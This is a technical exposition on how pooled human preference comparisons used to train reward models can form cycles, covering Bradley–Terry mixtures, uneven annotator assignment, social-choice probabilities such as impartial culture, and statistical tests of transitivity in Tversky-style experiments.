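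Whether strong preferences should count for more is a separate question. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) describe a college-admissions chatbot whose mostly well-off users would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Comparisons give too little weight to the few students to whom the information matters a great deal. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A curve that flattens limits how much anyone can gain by having, or pretending to have, a very strong opinion.

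Pooling can also produce preferences that don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, even without a cycle. Suppose half the annotators give A a score of 3 and both B and C a score of 0, while the other half give A and B a score of 0 and C a score of −3. No two annotators have opposite preferences on any pair. In the pool, p(A,B) = p(B,C) = 0.73, from which a single set of Bradley–Terry scores would predict p(A,C) = 0.88, but the pooled value is 0.95.

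Dong and colleagues measure this kind of misfit with the cycle sum, which is the sum of the log-odds of p(A,B), p(B,C) and p(C,A). Under a single Bradley–Terry score the sum is zero, because each item's score is added once and subtracted once. In the example just given, it is about −1.05. For the rotated groups it is about 0.33 at c = 1 and 1.13 at c = 2, and it approaches 3 log 2, or 2.08, as the annotators become strict rankers.

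### Two noisy groups can form a cycle

Strict rankers need at least three groups to form a cycle, but two groups of Bradley–Terry annotators can form one if the groups differ in size. For example, a cycle forms if 60% of the annotators score A at 1.7, B at 0 and C at 0.5, while the other 40% score A at −10, B at 0 and C at −1. The larger group ranks the answers ACB, and the smaller group ranks them in the opposite order, BCA.

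| Comparison | Larger group picks the first option | Smaller group picks the first option | Pooled choice probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with B | 0.846 | 0.000 | 0.507 |
| B with C | 0.378 | 0.731 | 0.519 |
| C with A | 0.231 | 1.000 | 0.539 |

The larger group determines the pooled result only for A against B, where its preference is strongest. It prefers A to C less strongly, and C to B less strongly still, so its members often pick the answer they like less on those pairs. The smaller group has the opposite preferences on both pairs and chooses more consistently, so it determines those results. Each group's ranking is transitive, but the pool prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

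This cycle is weak, and detecting the lead of 0.007 would take about 18,000 comparisons of A with B. A population with fewer noisy annotators and a strict minority produces a stronger cycle. Suppose 64% of the annotators give A a score of 1.76, C a score of 0.88 and B a score of 0, while the other 36% always follow the ranking BCA. Members of the larger group pick A over C with probability 0.71, and C over B with the same probability, because both leads are 0.88. The smaller group never makes either choice, so each has a pooled probability of 0.64 × 0.71 = 0.45. Members of the larger group pick A over B with probability 0.85, because that lead is 1.76, which gives a pooled probability of 0.64 × 0.85 = 0.55. A therefore beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a pooled probability of about 0.55.

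Pooling two groups of equal size cannot produce a cycle. Let x be the first group's score for A minus its score for B, and let y be the same difference for the second group. The pooled probability p(A,B) is above one half when σ(x) + σ(y) > 1. Since 1 − σ(y) = σ(−y), this is the same as σ(x) > σ(−y). Because the logistic function σ always increases, the condition reduces to x + y > 0. A therefore beats B exactly when A has the higher total score across the two groups. The same holds for every pair, so the majorities follow the order of the total scores and cannot form a cycle.

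The proof works for any increasing curve that treats the two options symmetrically, as long as both groups have the same curve. It fails when the shares differ, because the condition then depends on how far each probability is from one half, not just on the sum of the score differences.

Two groups of strict rankers still cannot form a cycle when some of their answers are guesses, even if one group guesses more than the other. Guessing only changes each group's effective share, and the group with the larger effective share wins every disputed pair. A cycle between two groups therefore requires errors that are more common on some pairs than on others, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

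Researchers also find mixtures with about this many groups when they fit the model to data. Chawla and colleagues infer the number of sets of scores from the data and report an effective number, which equals 1 if a single set has all the weight. It was 2.57 for human answers to the Moral Machine dilemmas, which ask whom a runaway car should sacrifice, and would be 1.96 for the 60/40 population above. In tests on synthetic data, their method recovered the true scores well for up to four groups but less well for five.

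### When different annotators judge different pairs

All of these results assume that each group contributes the same share of the judgments on every pair. If the shares vary, the pooled probability for each pair needs its own weights:

p(A,B) = w_1(A,B) p_1(A,B) + w_2(A,B) p_2(A,B) + …

Suppose one group of strict rankers has the ranking ABC and another has CBA. A developer collects comparisons of A with B and B with C from the first group, and later adds the second group's comparison of C with A.

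| Comparison | Who judges it | Their ranking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with B | first group | ABC | p(A,B) = 1 |
| B with C | first group | ABC | p(B,C) = 1 |
| C with A | second group | CBA | p(C,A) = 1 |

The result is a perfect cycle, even though the annotators made no errors. The three probabilities add up to 3, but the triangle inequality limits the sum to at most 2 when the shares are constant.

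A much smaller imbalance is enough to produce a weaker cycle. If the first group supplies 55% of the judgments comparing A with B and B with C, but 45% of those comparing C with A, all three steps have a probability of 0.55. Their total of 1.65 satisfies the triangle inequality, so that test doesn't detect the uneven assignment. Three equal groups of Bradley–Terry annotators with c between 1 and 2 could produce the same numbers.

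Two groups with opposite rankings can produce any set of pooled probabilities. They disagree on every pair, so the probability that A beats B is the share of judgments on that pair that came from the group that prefers A. A developer who controlled the assignment could set each pair's share separately, for any number of options. Without information about who judged which pairs, a violation of the triangle inequality is therefore not evidence that any annotator was inconsistent. Assigning annotators to pairs at random keeps the expected shares equal across pairs. If the dataset records who made each judgment, developers can also check whether the same people made most of the judgments on some pairs.

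Changing the instructions that annotators receive can have the same effect as changing the annotators. Siththaranjan and colleagues discuss HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which about half of the comparisons record which response was more helpful and the rest record which was less harmful. They call the criterion a hidden context because it affects the judgments but isn't an input to the reward model.

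A dangerous request might receive a full answer (A), a partial answer (B) and a refusal (C). Annotators might rank these ABC for helpfulness and CBA for harmlessness. If they judged A against B and B against C for helpfulness but C against A for harmlessness, the combined data would contain the perfect cycle in the table. Each item in HH-RLHF has only two responses, so such a cycle would have to run across similar requests. How often each pair appears in the data affects the scores that a reward model learns but not the pooled probabilities.

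### When each answer has its own raters

Some projects ask annotators to rate answers one at a time instead of comparing them. Counting how often a rating of answer A is higher than a rating of answer B turns the ratings into comparisons, but the result depends on whether the same person gave both ratings.

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
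| C | 3 | 4 | 8 | 5 |

The three raters rank the answers CAB, ABC and BCA. If each comparison uses only ratings by the same person, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives an example of this kind, in which three people assign an absolute score to every response and their pooled preferences form a cycle.

If the rater for each answer is instead drawn independently, A's rating may come from the harsh first rater and B's from the generous third. Each pair of answers then has nine equally likely combinations of raters. A beats B in five of them, B beats C in five, and C beats A in five. The cycle remains, but the probability of each win falls from 2/3 to 5/9. *On cyclic and nontransitive probabilities* (Vuksanovic and Hildebrand, 2020) presents these nine numbers as a set of three-sided dice in which each die tends to beat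 another.

Hugo Steinhaus and Stanisław Trybuła described such cycles between independent quantities in 1959, and mathematicians now call them the Steinhaus–Trybula paradox. Butler and Pogrebna (2018) write in *Predictably intransitive preferences* that the original application was to steel bars. When bars of three types are selected at random, a type A bar can be stronger than a type B bar more than half the time, and the same can be true of B over C and C over A.

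Butler and Pogrebna also retell Butler and Blavatskyy's 2018 example of three investment portfolios, whose numbers also work as ratings on a five-star scale. Suppose two thirds of raters give answer A four stars and the rest give it one. Everyone gives B three stars. One third give C five stars and the rest give it two. All three answers average three stars. With independent raters, A beats B and B beats C, each with probability 2/3. C beats A whenever C gets five stars, and also when C gets two and A gets one, so the probability that C beats A is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/3 = 5/9.

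Trybuła found the exact limit on such cycles. When independent scores form a three-cycle without ties, the smallest of the three probabilities plus the product of the other two is at most 1. The five-star example reaches this limit, because 5/9 + 2/3 × 2/3 = 1. If every step has a probability of at least m, then m + m² cannot exceed 1, so m is at most (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. The five-star example reaches this maximum if the share of raters who give A four stars and the share who give C two stars are both about 61.8% instead of two thirds.

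The condition also limits how strong two of the steps can be. *Non-Transitivity of the Win Ratio* (2023) notes that if two steps both have probabilities above 1/√2 (about 0.71), a third step cannot complete the cycle. The threshold is 0.75 for strict rankers who judge both options in each pair.

Independence rules out about half of the cyclic combinations of probabilities that strict rankers can produce, but few combinations overall. Vuksanovic and Hildebrand calculate that independent scores can produce 62.8% of all possible combinations for three pairs, compared with two thirds for strict rankers. The combinations in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A make up 1.1% of all possible combinations for independent scores, compared with 2.1% for strict rankers.

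Usiskin (1964), in *Max-Min Probabilities in the Voting Paradox*, compared the two ceilings for longer loops. When the same people judge both options in each pair, every step of a loop of n options can have probability up to (n − 1)/n. With independent scores, the ceiling rises much more slowly and never reaches 3/4. Later work showed that this ceiling equals 1 − 1/[4cos²(π/(n + 2))].

| Options in the loop | Ceiling with the same raters | Ceiling with independent raters |
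|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.618 |
| 4 | 0.750 | 0.667 |
| 5 | 0.800 | 0.692 |
| 10 | 0.900 | 0.732 |
| very many | approaches 1 | approaches 0.750 |

Ties, which are common on short rating scales, complicate these figures. *Local fluctuations, majorization, and nontransitivity in cube tilings of Z^d* (2026) describes a cycle whose winning probabilities are only 27/64, 28/64 and 29/64. Each option still wins more often than it loses, because some of the remaining comparisons are draws. Splitting the draws evenly between the two options would raise every probability above one half. The paper also constructs three quantities with equal averages that form a cycle without this adjustment, with probabilities of 132/256, 131/256 and 129/256.

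The same mathematics applies to one annotator whose opinion of each answer varies independently from one comparison to the next. Makhijani and Ugander point out that such a person can produce a cycle if this noise has a different distribution for each answer. The noise must also be lopsided, as it would be for an annotator who usually gives C two stars but occasionally gives it five. If the noise is symmetric, the answer with the higher average score wins more than half the time, even when some answers have more noise than others, so there is no cycle.

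## How likely a pooled cycle is, and which patterns of disagreement rule it out

How often strict rankers produce a cycle depends on how common each ranking is, which nobody knows for most sets of answers. Social choice theorists have instead calculated the probability under simple assumptions. Their best-known results concern three options.

### Three options

Suppose that each annotator independently holds one of the six rankings with equal probability, an assumption called impartial culture. Three annotators then have 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible combinations of rankings. If two of them share a ranking, the majority agrees with that ranking on every pair, so a cycle requires three different rankings. These must be either ABC, BCA and CAB or their reverses. Each set can be assigned to the three annotators in six ways, so 12 of the 216 combinations, or 5.6%, are cyclic.

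The probability of a pooled cycle is 6.9% with five annotators and 8.4% with 25, and it approaches 8.77% as the number of annotators grows. The French mathematician Georges-Théodule Guilbaud published this limit in 1952. His only explanation, according to Monjardet's *Liminary on Guilbaud's 1952 paper*, was a puzzling reference to "the usual methods".

One can reconstruct the calculation from the three steps "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". A random ranking agrees with each step half the time. If the three majorities were independent, they would all point the same way round the loop with probability 2/8, or 25%. But a ranking agrees with both the first two steps only if it is ABC, which happens one time in six, not the one in four that independence would give. The same holds for the other pairs, so any two steps have a correlation of −1/3. With very many annotators, the three vote margins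 follow a joint normal distribution with these correlations, and all three have the same sign with probability 1/4 − (3/2π) arcsin(1/3), or 0.0877. Individual annotators' consistency therefore reduces the chance of a cycle from 25% to about 9%.

The other common assumption gives the same probability to every set of six shares that add up to 1, instead of fixing each ranking's share at one sixth. Gehrlein and Fishburn (1976) studied this assumption in *Condorcet's paradox and anonymous preference profiles*. Under it, the probability of a cycle in a large population is 1/16, or 6.25%. Liu and colleagues estimated it at about 6% by simulation.

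The figure of 1/16 has a simple geometric explanation. Two annotators with opposite rankings cancel out on every pair, so only the net shares matter: x = a − a′ for ABC, y = b − b′ for BCA and z = c − c′ for CAB. The margins of the three steps are then:

- p(A,B) − p(B,A) = x + z − y
- p(B,C) − p(C,B) = x + y − z
- p(C,A) − p(A,C) = y + z − x

All three are positive exactly when x, y and z could be the sides of a triangle, with each smaller than the other two combined. The opposite cycle occurs when the same is true of −x, −y and −z. If all sets of shares are equally likely, the three net shares have the same sign with probability 1/4. Their sizes fit a triangle with probability 1/4 too, the same as the chance that a stick broken at two random points yields pieces that can form one. Multiplying the two gives a 1/16 chance of a cycle in either direction.

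Neither assumption describes annotators realistically. Under impartial culture, the population is evenly split on every pair, even if one answer is correct and the other is gibberish. Gehrlein and Lepelley (2010) acknowledge in *The Value of Research Based on Simple Assumptions about Voters' Preferences* that such models are often criticized, although researchers continue to use them.

This even split makes cycles unusually likely. Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman (2003) prove in *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles* that, for three options and a very large sample, no population without a cycle of its own gives a higher probability than 8.77%. The probability is zero unless all three pairs are tied in the population. Suppose the population prefers A to B. A large sample will too, which rules out the cycle in which B beats A. The other cycle needs B to beat C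 and C to beat A. If the population's majorities are transitive, the population must clearly prefer C to B or A to C, and a large sample will too.

Letting annotators rank answers as equal lowers the probability of a cycle further. Tsetlin and colleagues cite a simulation with 1,000,001 voters in which the probability fell from 8.8% to 5.6% when ties were allowed and all 13 possible rankings were equally likely.

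The upper limit of 8.77% does not apply to small samples. Tsetlin and colleagues describe a population where slightly more than half rank the options ABC and the rest split evenly between BCA and CAB. With shares of 50.2%, 24.9% and 24.9%, a sample of 101 annotators produces a cycle about 48% of the time, because the ABC group often falls just short of a majority. A sample of a million almost never does. They write that the probability can come close to one half for any fixed sample size, but this is not true of very small samples. Three annotators who rank without ties form a cycle with probability at most 2/9, whatever the population. For more than three options, Tsetlin and colleagues only conjecture that impartial culture is the worst case.

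Feld and Grofman, in *Partial single peakedness*, similarly argue that small departures from impartial culture virtually guarantee transitive majorities. But a departure that favours ABC, BCA and CAB equally makes the population itself cyclic. If the shares of the six rankings move away from one sixth in a random direction, the population becomes cyclic about 9% of the time.

### Many responses and few annotators

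Language models can generate any number of responses to a prompt, and each additional response creates new ways for a cycle to form. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option with pooled probability above one half, and one measure of how likely cycles are is how often no such option exists. Without ties, a set of options with no Condorcet winner must contain a cycle, because one can always move from an option to another that beats it, and eventually an option must come up twice.

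In *Generating random weak orders and the probability of a Condorcet winner*, Maassen and Bezembinder calculate exact probabilities under impartial culture for three to six voters. The table gives the chance that no option is a Condorcet winner, and its last column gives the limit as the number of annotators grows.

| Options | Three annotators | Five annotators | Very many annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
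| 3 | 5.6% | 6.9% | 8.8% |
| 5 | 16.0% | 20.0% | 25.1% |
| 10 | 32.4% | 39.7% | 48.9% |

The chance of at least one cycle is higher with more than three options, since a cycle can also occur among options that all lose to a Condorcet winner. Ten options contain 120 sets of three. With three annotators, each set is cyclic with probability 1/18, so an average of 6.7 sets are cyclic.

Liu and colleagues prove that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. If at least three annotators each rank the same n responses, then

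P(at least one cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. Here n counts responses, not annotators. Under impartial culture, the same constants work for any number of annotators from three upwards.

The proof divides the n responses into separate sets of three. Under impartial culture, an annotator's ranking within one set is independent of their ranking within another. With three annotators, each set avoids a cycle with probability 17/18, so all of them do with probability (17/18)^(n/3) when n is a multiple of three. The chance of a cycle is therefore at least 43% for 30 responses and 84% for 100. These bounds are low because the proof doesn't count cycles that include responses from different sets. For ten responses, the bound is only 16%, about half the value in the table.

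The case of four annotators requires a different argument because their majority preferences cannot form a cycle of three responses. Any majority among four annotators is at least 3/4, and three such majorities in a cycle would violate the triangle inequality. Liu and colleagues instead use sets of four responses, which yields a much weaker guarantee of about 1% for 100 responses.

The theorem also extends to populations in which some responses are better than others. In the Luce model, each response has a positive weight λ. An annotator's first choice is drawn at random, with each response's chance proportional to its weight. The second choice is drawn from the remaining responses by the same rule, and so on until the ranking is complete. Equal weights give impartial culture. The theorem still holds if all the weights lie between a fixed minimum L and a fixed maximum H, but the constants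 depend on L, H and the number of annotators.

That dependence greatly weakens the guarantee. For a panel of m annotators, other than four, the proof shows that each set of three responses has at least a (L²/6H²)^m probability of being cyclic. With three annotators and a tenfold range of weights, this bound is 1 in 216 million, and it would take about 450 million responses to guarantee even a 50% chance of a cycle. Real probabilities are far higher. For example, three responses with weights of 3, 2 and 1 form a cycle among three annotators one time in 30. But the bound shrinks rapidly as m increases, and so does the actual probability when the weights are clearly different.

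### Panel cycles and population cycles

A panel is the particular group of annotators who judged a set of responses, and the population is everyone from whom they came. The Luce model never produces a cycle in the population. To see which of A and B an annotator ranks higher, one can ignore every draw until one of the two comes up. At that point the odds are λ_A to λ_B, so

p(A,B) = λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B)

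This is the Bradley–Terry formula with scores equal to log λ, so the population satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. The cycles in the Luce model theorem therefore all come from the finite size of the panel.

They become common because the weights must fit into a fixed range. If 100 responses are spread evenly over a tenfold range on a logarithmic scale, neighbouring responses differ in score by only 0.023, and the better one wins with probability 0.506. It would take about 28,000 annotators to be reasonably sure which is better. A panel of three will get many such pairs wrong, and some of its errors will form cycles.

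Even a response that is much better than the others can lose some comparisons. Suppose one response has a weight of 10 and 1,000 others each have a weight of 1. The population prefers the first to each rival with probability 0.91. In a panel of three, each rival has a 2.3% chance of winning at least two votes against it, so about 23 rivals beat it on average. With 25 annotators, the average falls to about 0.00005. Liu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed panel of at least three annotators, the probability of a Condorcet winner falls to zero as the number of responses, n, grows. Apart from logarithmic factors, it falls in proportion to 1/√n for three annotators and 1/n for any even number. But as the example shows, a winner can be missing simply because there are too few annotators.

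By contrast, a larger panel reproduces a population cycle more reliably. The next table compares three populations: one that follows the Luce model with weights of 3, 2 and 1; one with impartial culture; and the 45/30/25 population of ABC, BCA and CAB rankers.

| Annotators in the panel | Luce, weights 3, 2, 1 | Impartial culture | 45/30/25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3% | 5.6% | 20% |
| 101 | under 0.2% | 8.7% | 84% |
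| 1,001 | practically 0% | 8.8% | 99.9% |

With only three annotators, a cycle is fairly unlikely in all three cases, and observing one does not settle which kind of population it came from. Larger panels make the difference clear, because adding annotators removes the cycle in the first population and confirms it in the third. Impartial culture is a borderline case, because every pair is exactly tied and there is no majority preference for more annotators to reveal.

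Liu and colleagues conclude from their theorems that a reward model will, with high probability, fail to capture human preferences accurately. Under the Luce model, this is true of the panel's majority votes but not of the population's preferences, which a Bradley–Terry reward model can represent exactly. Their conclusion is stronger if the goal is to capture the panel's own views, as it would be for a committee that sets policy. A developer who uses annotators as a sample of future users has less reason to reproduce every majority vote of a small panel. A cycle in the population would be a more serious problem for that developer, but the theorems neither prove nor rule out such a cycle.

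### When the population cannot have a cycle

Among strict rankers, the triangle condition on net shares allows a population cycle over A, B and C only if two requirements are met. ABC, BCA and CAB must all have more supporters than their reverses, or all have fewer, and no net share can be as large in magnitude as the other two combined. If every set of three options fails at least one of these requirements and no pair is tied, the population has no cycle of any length.

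The second requirement fails most simply when one ranking has more than half of the judgments, since it then wins every pair. This is likely when annotators judge by a shared standard, such as whether a calculation is correct. But a ranking can also win every pair with much less support if the others largely cancel out. Suppose the shares are 30% ABC, 20% BCA, 20% CAB, 15% BAC, 10% ACB and 5% CBA. Subtracting the share of each reverse ranking leaves net shares of 25% for ABC, 10% for BCA and 5% for CAB. Because 25 is more than 10 + 5, the majorities follow ABC, with p(A,B) = 0.60, p(B,C) = 0.65 and p(A,C) = 0.55.

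Other conditions allow more disagreement but limit its form. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majorities are transitive if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options lie along a line, each person has a favourite point on it, and options become less attractive as one moves away from that point in either direction. For example, if answers differ in length, someone who likes short answers will prefer a medium answer to a long one, and someone who likes long answers will prefer it to a short one, so nobody ranks the medium answer last. A cycle of three options needs some people to rank each option last, because it requires all three of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, or all three of their reverses, and each option is last once in either set.

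Black's argument for any number of options shows that no answer beats the median annotator's favourite, where annotators are ordered by the length of their favourite answer. Everyone whose favourite is at least as long as the median annotator's prefers that answer to any shorter one, and they make up at least half of the annotators. Likewise, at least half prefer it to any longer answer. Removing that answer and repeating the argument for the rest produces a complete majority ranking if there are no ties.

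People may well disagree in this way about formality, technical detail or how cautious an answer should be. For example, a risky request could get a full answer, a partial answer or a refusal. If annotators differ only in how much caution they want, none of them ranks the partial answer last. But some may rank it last because they think it is too vague to help and too revealing to be safe, and then preferences are no longer single-peaked. The same happens if annotators care about length and tone separately.

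A few exceptions can be enough to produce a cycle, though only a weak one. Suppose 49.5% of annotators rank three answers short, medium, long, another 49.5% rank them medium, long, short, and the remaining 1% rank them long, short, medium. Only that 1% rank the medium answer last. Yet the short answer beats the medium one with 50.5%, the medium one beats the long one with 99%, and the long one beats the short one with 50.5%.

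In other populations, a small single-peaked group can prevent a cycle. If 90% of annotators follow impartial culture and the other 10% are spread evenly over the four single-peaked rankings, a randomly chosen annotator prefers the medium answer to each of the others with probability 0.525. The medium answer is therefore a Condorcet winner, and the three answers cannot form a cycle. This supports Feld and Grofman's point about small departures from impartial culture, but a panel would need about 1,500 annotators to detect the medium answer's lead reliably.

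Amartya Sen generalised Black's condition in 1966. His condition, value restriction, requires every set of three options to include one that nobody ranks first, one that nobody ranks second, or one that nobody ranks last. Regenwetter and Grofman, in *Choosing Subsets*, describe it as sufficient for transitive majorities and restate it in terms of probabilities. In the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, each option takes every position once, and the same is true of their reverses. If nobody ranks a particular option in a particular position, one ranking is missing from each group, so neither cycle can form.

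Single-peaked preferences meet Sen's condition because no annotator ranks the middle option last. The condition might also hold because no one ranks a bland compromise first, or because no one ranks a joke second, since some annotators love it and the rest hate it. The excluded position can differ from one set of three options to another, so the options don't all have to fit on one line.

Taken literally, value restriction fails as soon as all six rankings occur, which is likely in any large pool. A more practical version uses net shares. Regenwetter, Marley and Grofman (2003), in *General concepts of value restriction and preference majority*, discuss two conditions, net value restriction and net preference majority. For three options without ties, net value restriction holds when the net shares of ABC, BCA and CAB do not all have the same sign, and net preference majority holds when one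 net share is larger in absolute value than the other two combined. The majorities are transitive if either condition holds and form a cycle if neither does. Four US election surveys had transitive majorities even though they violated Sen's original value restriction.

These guarantees assume strict rankers and shares that stay constant across pairs, and they can fail when annotators make random errors. In the earlier 60/40 example of two noisy groups, one ranking has a majority and both groups place C in the middle, so their scores satisfy both Sen's condition and Black's. The pooled preferences still form a cycle because the errors have the same effect as adding the four missing rankings.

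### Normally distributed utilities

A condition on how strongly annotators prefer one answer to another can also rule out a cycle. Regenwetter and colleagues credit Halff (1976) with showing that weak stochastic transitivity holds whenever utilities have a joint normal distribution. Suppose each annotator has a utility for every answer and picks the one with the higher utility. A beats B when U(A) − U(B) is positive for more than half of the annotators, which means that the median difference is positive. The mean of U(A) − U(B) plus the mean of U(B) − U(C) equals the mean of U(A) − U(C). Medians do not generally add up in this way, which is why majorities can form a cycle. But if utilities are jointly normal, every difference between two of them is also normal, so its median equals its mean. The majorities then follow the order of the mean utilities and cannot form a cycle.

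The spread of opinion can vary from answer to answer, and opinions about different answers can be correlated. He and Natenzon treat this model, known as covariance probit, as a special case of a formula that Halff proposed:

p(A,B) = F([u(A) − u(B)] / d(A,B))

Here u is a utility function and F is an increasing function with F(0) = 1/2. In the normal case, u(A) is the average utility of A, and d(A,B) is the standard deviation of the difference between the utilities of A and B. Dividing by d(A,B) changes the size of the majority but not which answer wins. Bradley–Terry errors don't change the winner either, because they are as likely to favour one answer as the other.

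Annotators can therefore judge by several criteria without producing a cycle, as long as the importance they attach to each criterion varies in the right way. Take the earlier example of answers that differ in accuracy, brevity and friendliness, and give each answer 2, 1 or 0 points on each criterion:

| | Accuracy | Brevity | Friendliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 2 |

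Suppose an annotator's utility is a weighted sum of these points, and the weights are independent and normally distributed across annotators, with means of 1 for accuracy, 0.7 for brevity and 0.6 for friendliness. The average utilities are then 2.6 for A, 2.4 for B and 1.9 for C. If each weight has a standard deviation of 1, the probability is 0.53 that A beats B, 0.58 that B beats C and 0.61 that A beats C. Annotators disagree widely, and all six rankings occur, but the pooled preferences contain no cycle.

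If the annotators instead form three camps that each care about a single criterion, shares of 45%, 30% and 25% produce a cycle. Whether a cycle appears therefore depends on how the weights are distributed across annotators, as well as on how many criteria they use. A cycle is more plausible when annotators come from distinct professions or political groups, or follow different instructions, than when their views vary gradually around a common one.

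Even if utilities are not exactly normal, a cycle is ruled out when the difference in utility between every two answers is distributed symmetrically around its average and the answers' average utilities are unequal. Two camps of equal size meet the symmetry condition even if they are far apart, which also explains why they cannot form a cycle. Three camps, or two of unequal size, generally do not meet it. The earlier population with a minority that finds one answer offensive also fails it, because the minority pulls the average down without moving the median.

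## Telling a pooled cycle from noise and from inconsistent individuals

A cycle in pooled comparisons can arise in four ways. The sample may be so small that chance has reversed a majority. The annotators may belong to groups that each follow a consistent ranking or score. Different people may have judged different pairs. Or some annotators may have cyclic preferences themselves, repeatedly choosing A over B, B over C and C over A.

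The pooled probabilities are rarely enough to tell which explanation is right. Larger samples, complete triples (in which one annotator compares all three pairs) and repeated judgments are more informative. The table shows the results to expect under each explanation if annotators make no errors.

| Source of the cycle | Many more comparisons | The same people judge all three pairs | Each person judges the triple twice |
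|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | cycle disappears | cycle may remain in a small sample | each person gives the same ranking twice |
| Consistent groups | cycle remains | cycle remains, but no individual's choices form one | each person gives the same ranking twice |
| Uneven assignment | cycle remains | cycle disappears | each person gives the same ranking twice |
| Cyclic individuals | cycle remains | cycle remains, and some individuals' choices form one | some people give the same cycle twice |

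These predictions hold only approximately when annotators make errors. If an annotator follows a ranking but makes a mistake on each pair with probability e, the three choices form a cycle with probability e(1 − e). That is 9% when e is 10%, and 25% for someone who guesses every time. One cyclic triple is therefore weak evidence that an annotator's preferences are cyclic, and seeing the same cycle again is much stronger evidence. With 10% errors, a person who has shown a cycle once will show it again 73% of the time if the preference is real, but only about 7% of the time if the first cycle came from a mistake.

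Mistakes also produce one direction of the cycle more often than the other. Suppose everyone ranks A above B and B above C, and errs on 10% of comparisons. The cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A needs one mistake, and the opposite cycle needs two, so the first occurs in 8.1% of triples and the second in 0.9%. According to *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data*, several studies nevertheless treated an excess of one cycle over its reverse as support for a theory of intransitive choice.

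### Tversky's experiment

Psychologists have argued for decades about how to separate these explanations for a single person's choices. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to show that people's preferences can be predictably cyclic. The experiment used five gambles, A to E, with the prize falling slightly from each to the next and the chance of winning rising by 1/24, from 7/24 for A to 11/24 for E. Participants saw each chance as a sector of a wheel. Neighbouring wheels look almost alike, so a person might choose between them by prize. The wheels for A and E clearly differ, so the same person might choose between those two by the chance of winning. That person would prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to E, but E to A.

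Tversky started with 18 volunteers and kept the eight who had seemed most prone to such choices in a preliminary session. Each compared all ten pairs 20 times, with other gambles in between to make earlier answers harder to remember. Tversky counted a participant as preferring whichever gamble in a pair they chose more than half the time, and took violations of weak stochastic transitivity as evidence of intransitive preferences. Random mistakes alone could not explain such violations, because a person who follows one ranking and errs less than half the time on every pair still satisfies weak stochastic transitivity.

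But with only 20 choices per pair, the observed majorities can form a cycle even when the underlying probabilities do not. Tversky therefore needed a significance test, and the standard one does not work here.

### Why the ordinary chi-square test fails

The test fits the data twice, once allowing any probabilities and once allowing only probabilities that satisfy the condition. The test statistic, G², is twice the difference between the two log-likelihoods. If the condition is true and fixes a probability at one value, such as p = 1/2, G² follows a chi-square distribution in large samples.

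Transitivity conditions are inequalities, which changes the distribution of G². Suppose the condition is p ≤ 1/2 and the true value is exactly 1/2. In about half of all samples, the observed proportion is below 1/2, so the condition fits perfectly and G² is zero. In the other half, G² follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. Overall, G² follows an equal mixture of the two, and the 5% cutoff is 2.71 instead of the usual 3.84. With several inequalities, the mixture has more components, and their weights depend on the shape of the permitted region near the best-fitting point. Statisticians call this a chi-bar-square distribution.

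When three observed majorities form a cycle, the closest fit that satisfies weak stochastic transitivity moves the weakest majority to one half and leaves the other two unchanged. G² therefore depends only on the weakest majority. In the most cautious version of the test, a cycle of three options is significant only if every majority would be significant by itself, which requires at least 14 out of 20 for each pair when there are 20 choices per pair.

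Tversky tried to allow for the boundary problem but failed. Falmagne and Iverson (1985), in *Statistical issues in measurement*, used a correct distribution and found that only one of Tversky's violations was statistically significant. Regenwetter and colleagues counted more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years and fewer than 25 of Falmagne and Iverson's correction. They also found 110 studies published after 1985 that still credited Tversky with demonstrating violations of transitivity or of rational choice. A Bayesian reanalysis in 2005 favoured Tversky's conclusion over the other models it considered, but Regenwetter and colleagues object that those models did not include a mixture of rankings.

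A non-significant result is not strong evidence against a cycle either. In the strongest three-cycle that strict rankers can produce, each step has a probability of 2/3. If a person's choices followed those probabilities independently, 20 choices per pair would reach the 14-out-of-20 threshold at all three steps only about 11% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting the cycle would take roughly 80 choices per pair. For the 45/30/25 population, whose weakest step is 0.55, the same chance would take about 620 comparisons of C with A.

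### Testing for a mixture of rankings

Even a significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity would not show that a person has cyclic preferences. The adviser who always picks the nearest meeting place never has a cyclic preference, but her choices give a significant G² of 3.40.

Regenwetter and colleagues tested whether choices fit the linear ordering polytope, the set of choice probabilities that some mixture of strict rankings can produce. With five options, this means checking 20 triangle inequalities together. They applied the test to Tversky's participants, to 107 datasets that pooled choices across people, and to a new experiment.

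| Data | Datasets | Outside the polytope | Significantly outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky's participants | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Earlier studies, pooled across people | 107 | 12 | 4 |
| New experiment, one person and one set of gambles at a time | 54 | 18 | 2 |

Regenwetter and colleagues found four significant results in 107 datasets. At the 5% level, chance alone would produce about five even if every population lay on the boundary of the polytope, so these four are no evidence against a mixture of rankings. However, Regenwetter and colleagues put little weight on these pooled results because some of the studies did not separate a person's comparisons and let participants revise earlier choices.

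The new experiment repeated Tversky's with 18 students and no preselection. It used Tversky's gambles at 2007 prices, a second set of cash gambles with equal expected values, and a third set with goods such as film rentals and sandwiches as prizes. Each student compared every pair 20 times and made 818 choices in total. Regenwetter and colleagues attribute the two significant violations to chance. But both came from the same student, each with a p-value below 0.01, which suggests that this student's choices did not come from independent draws of a ranking.

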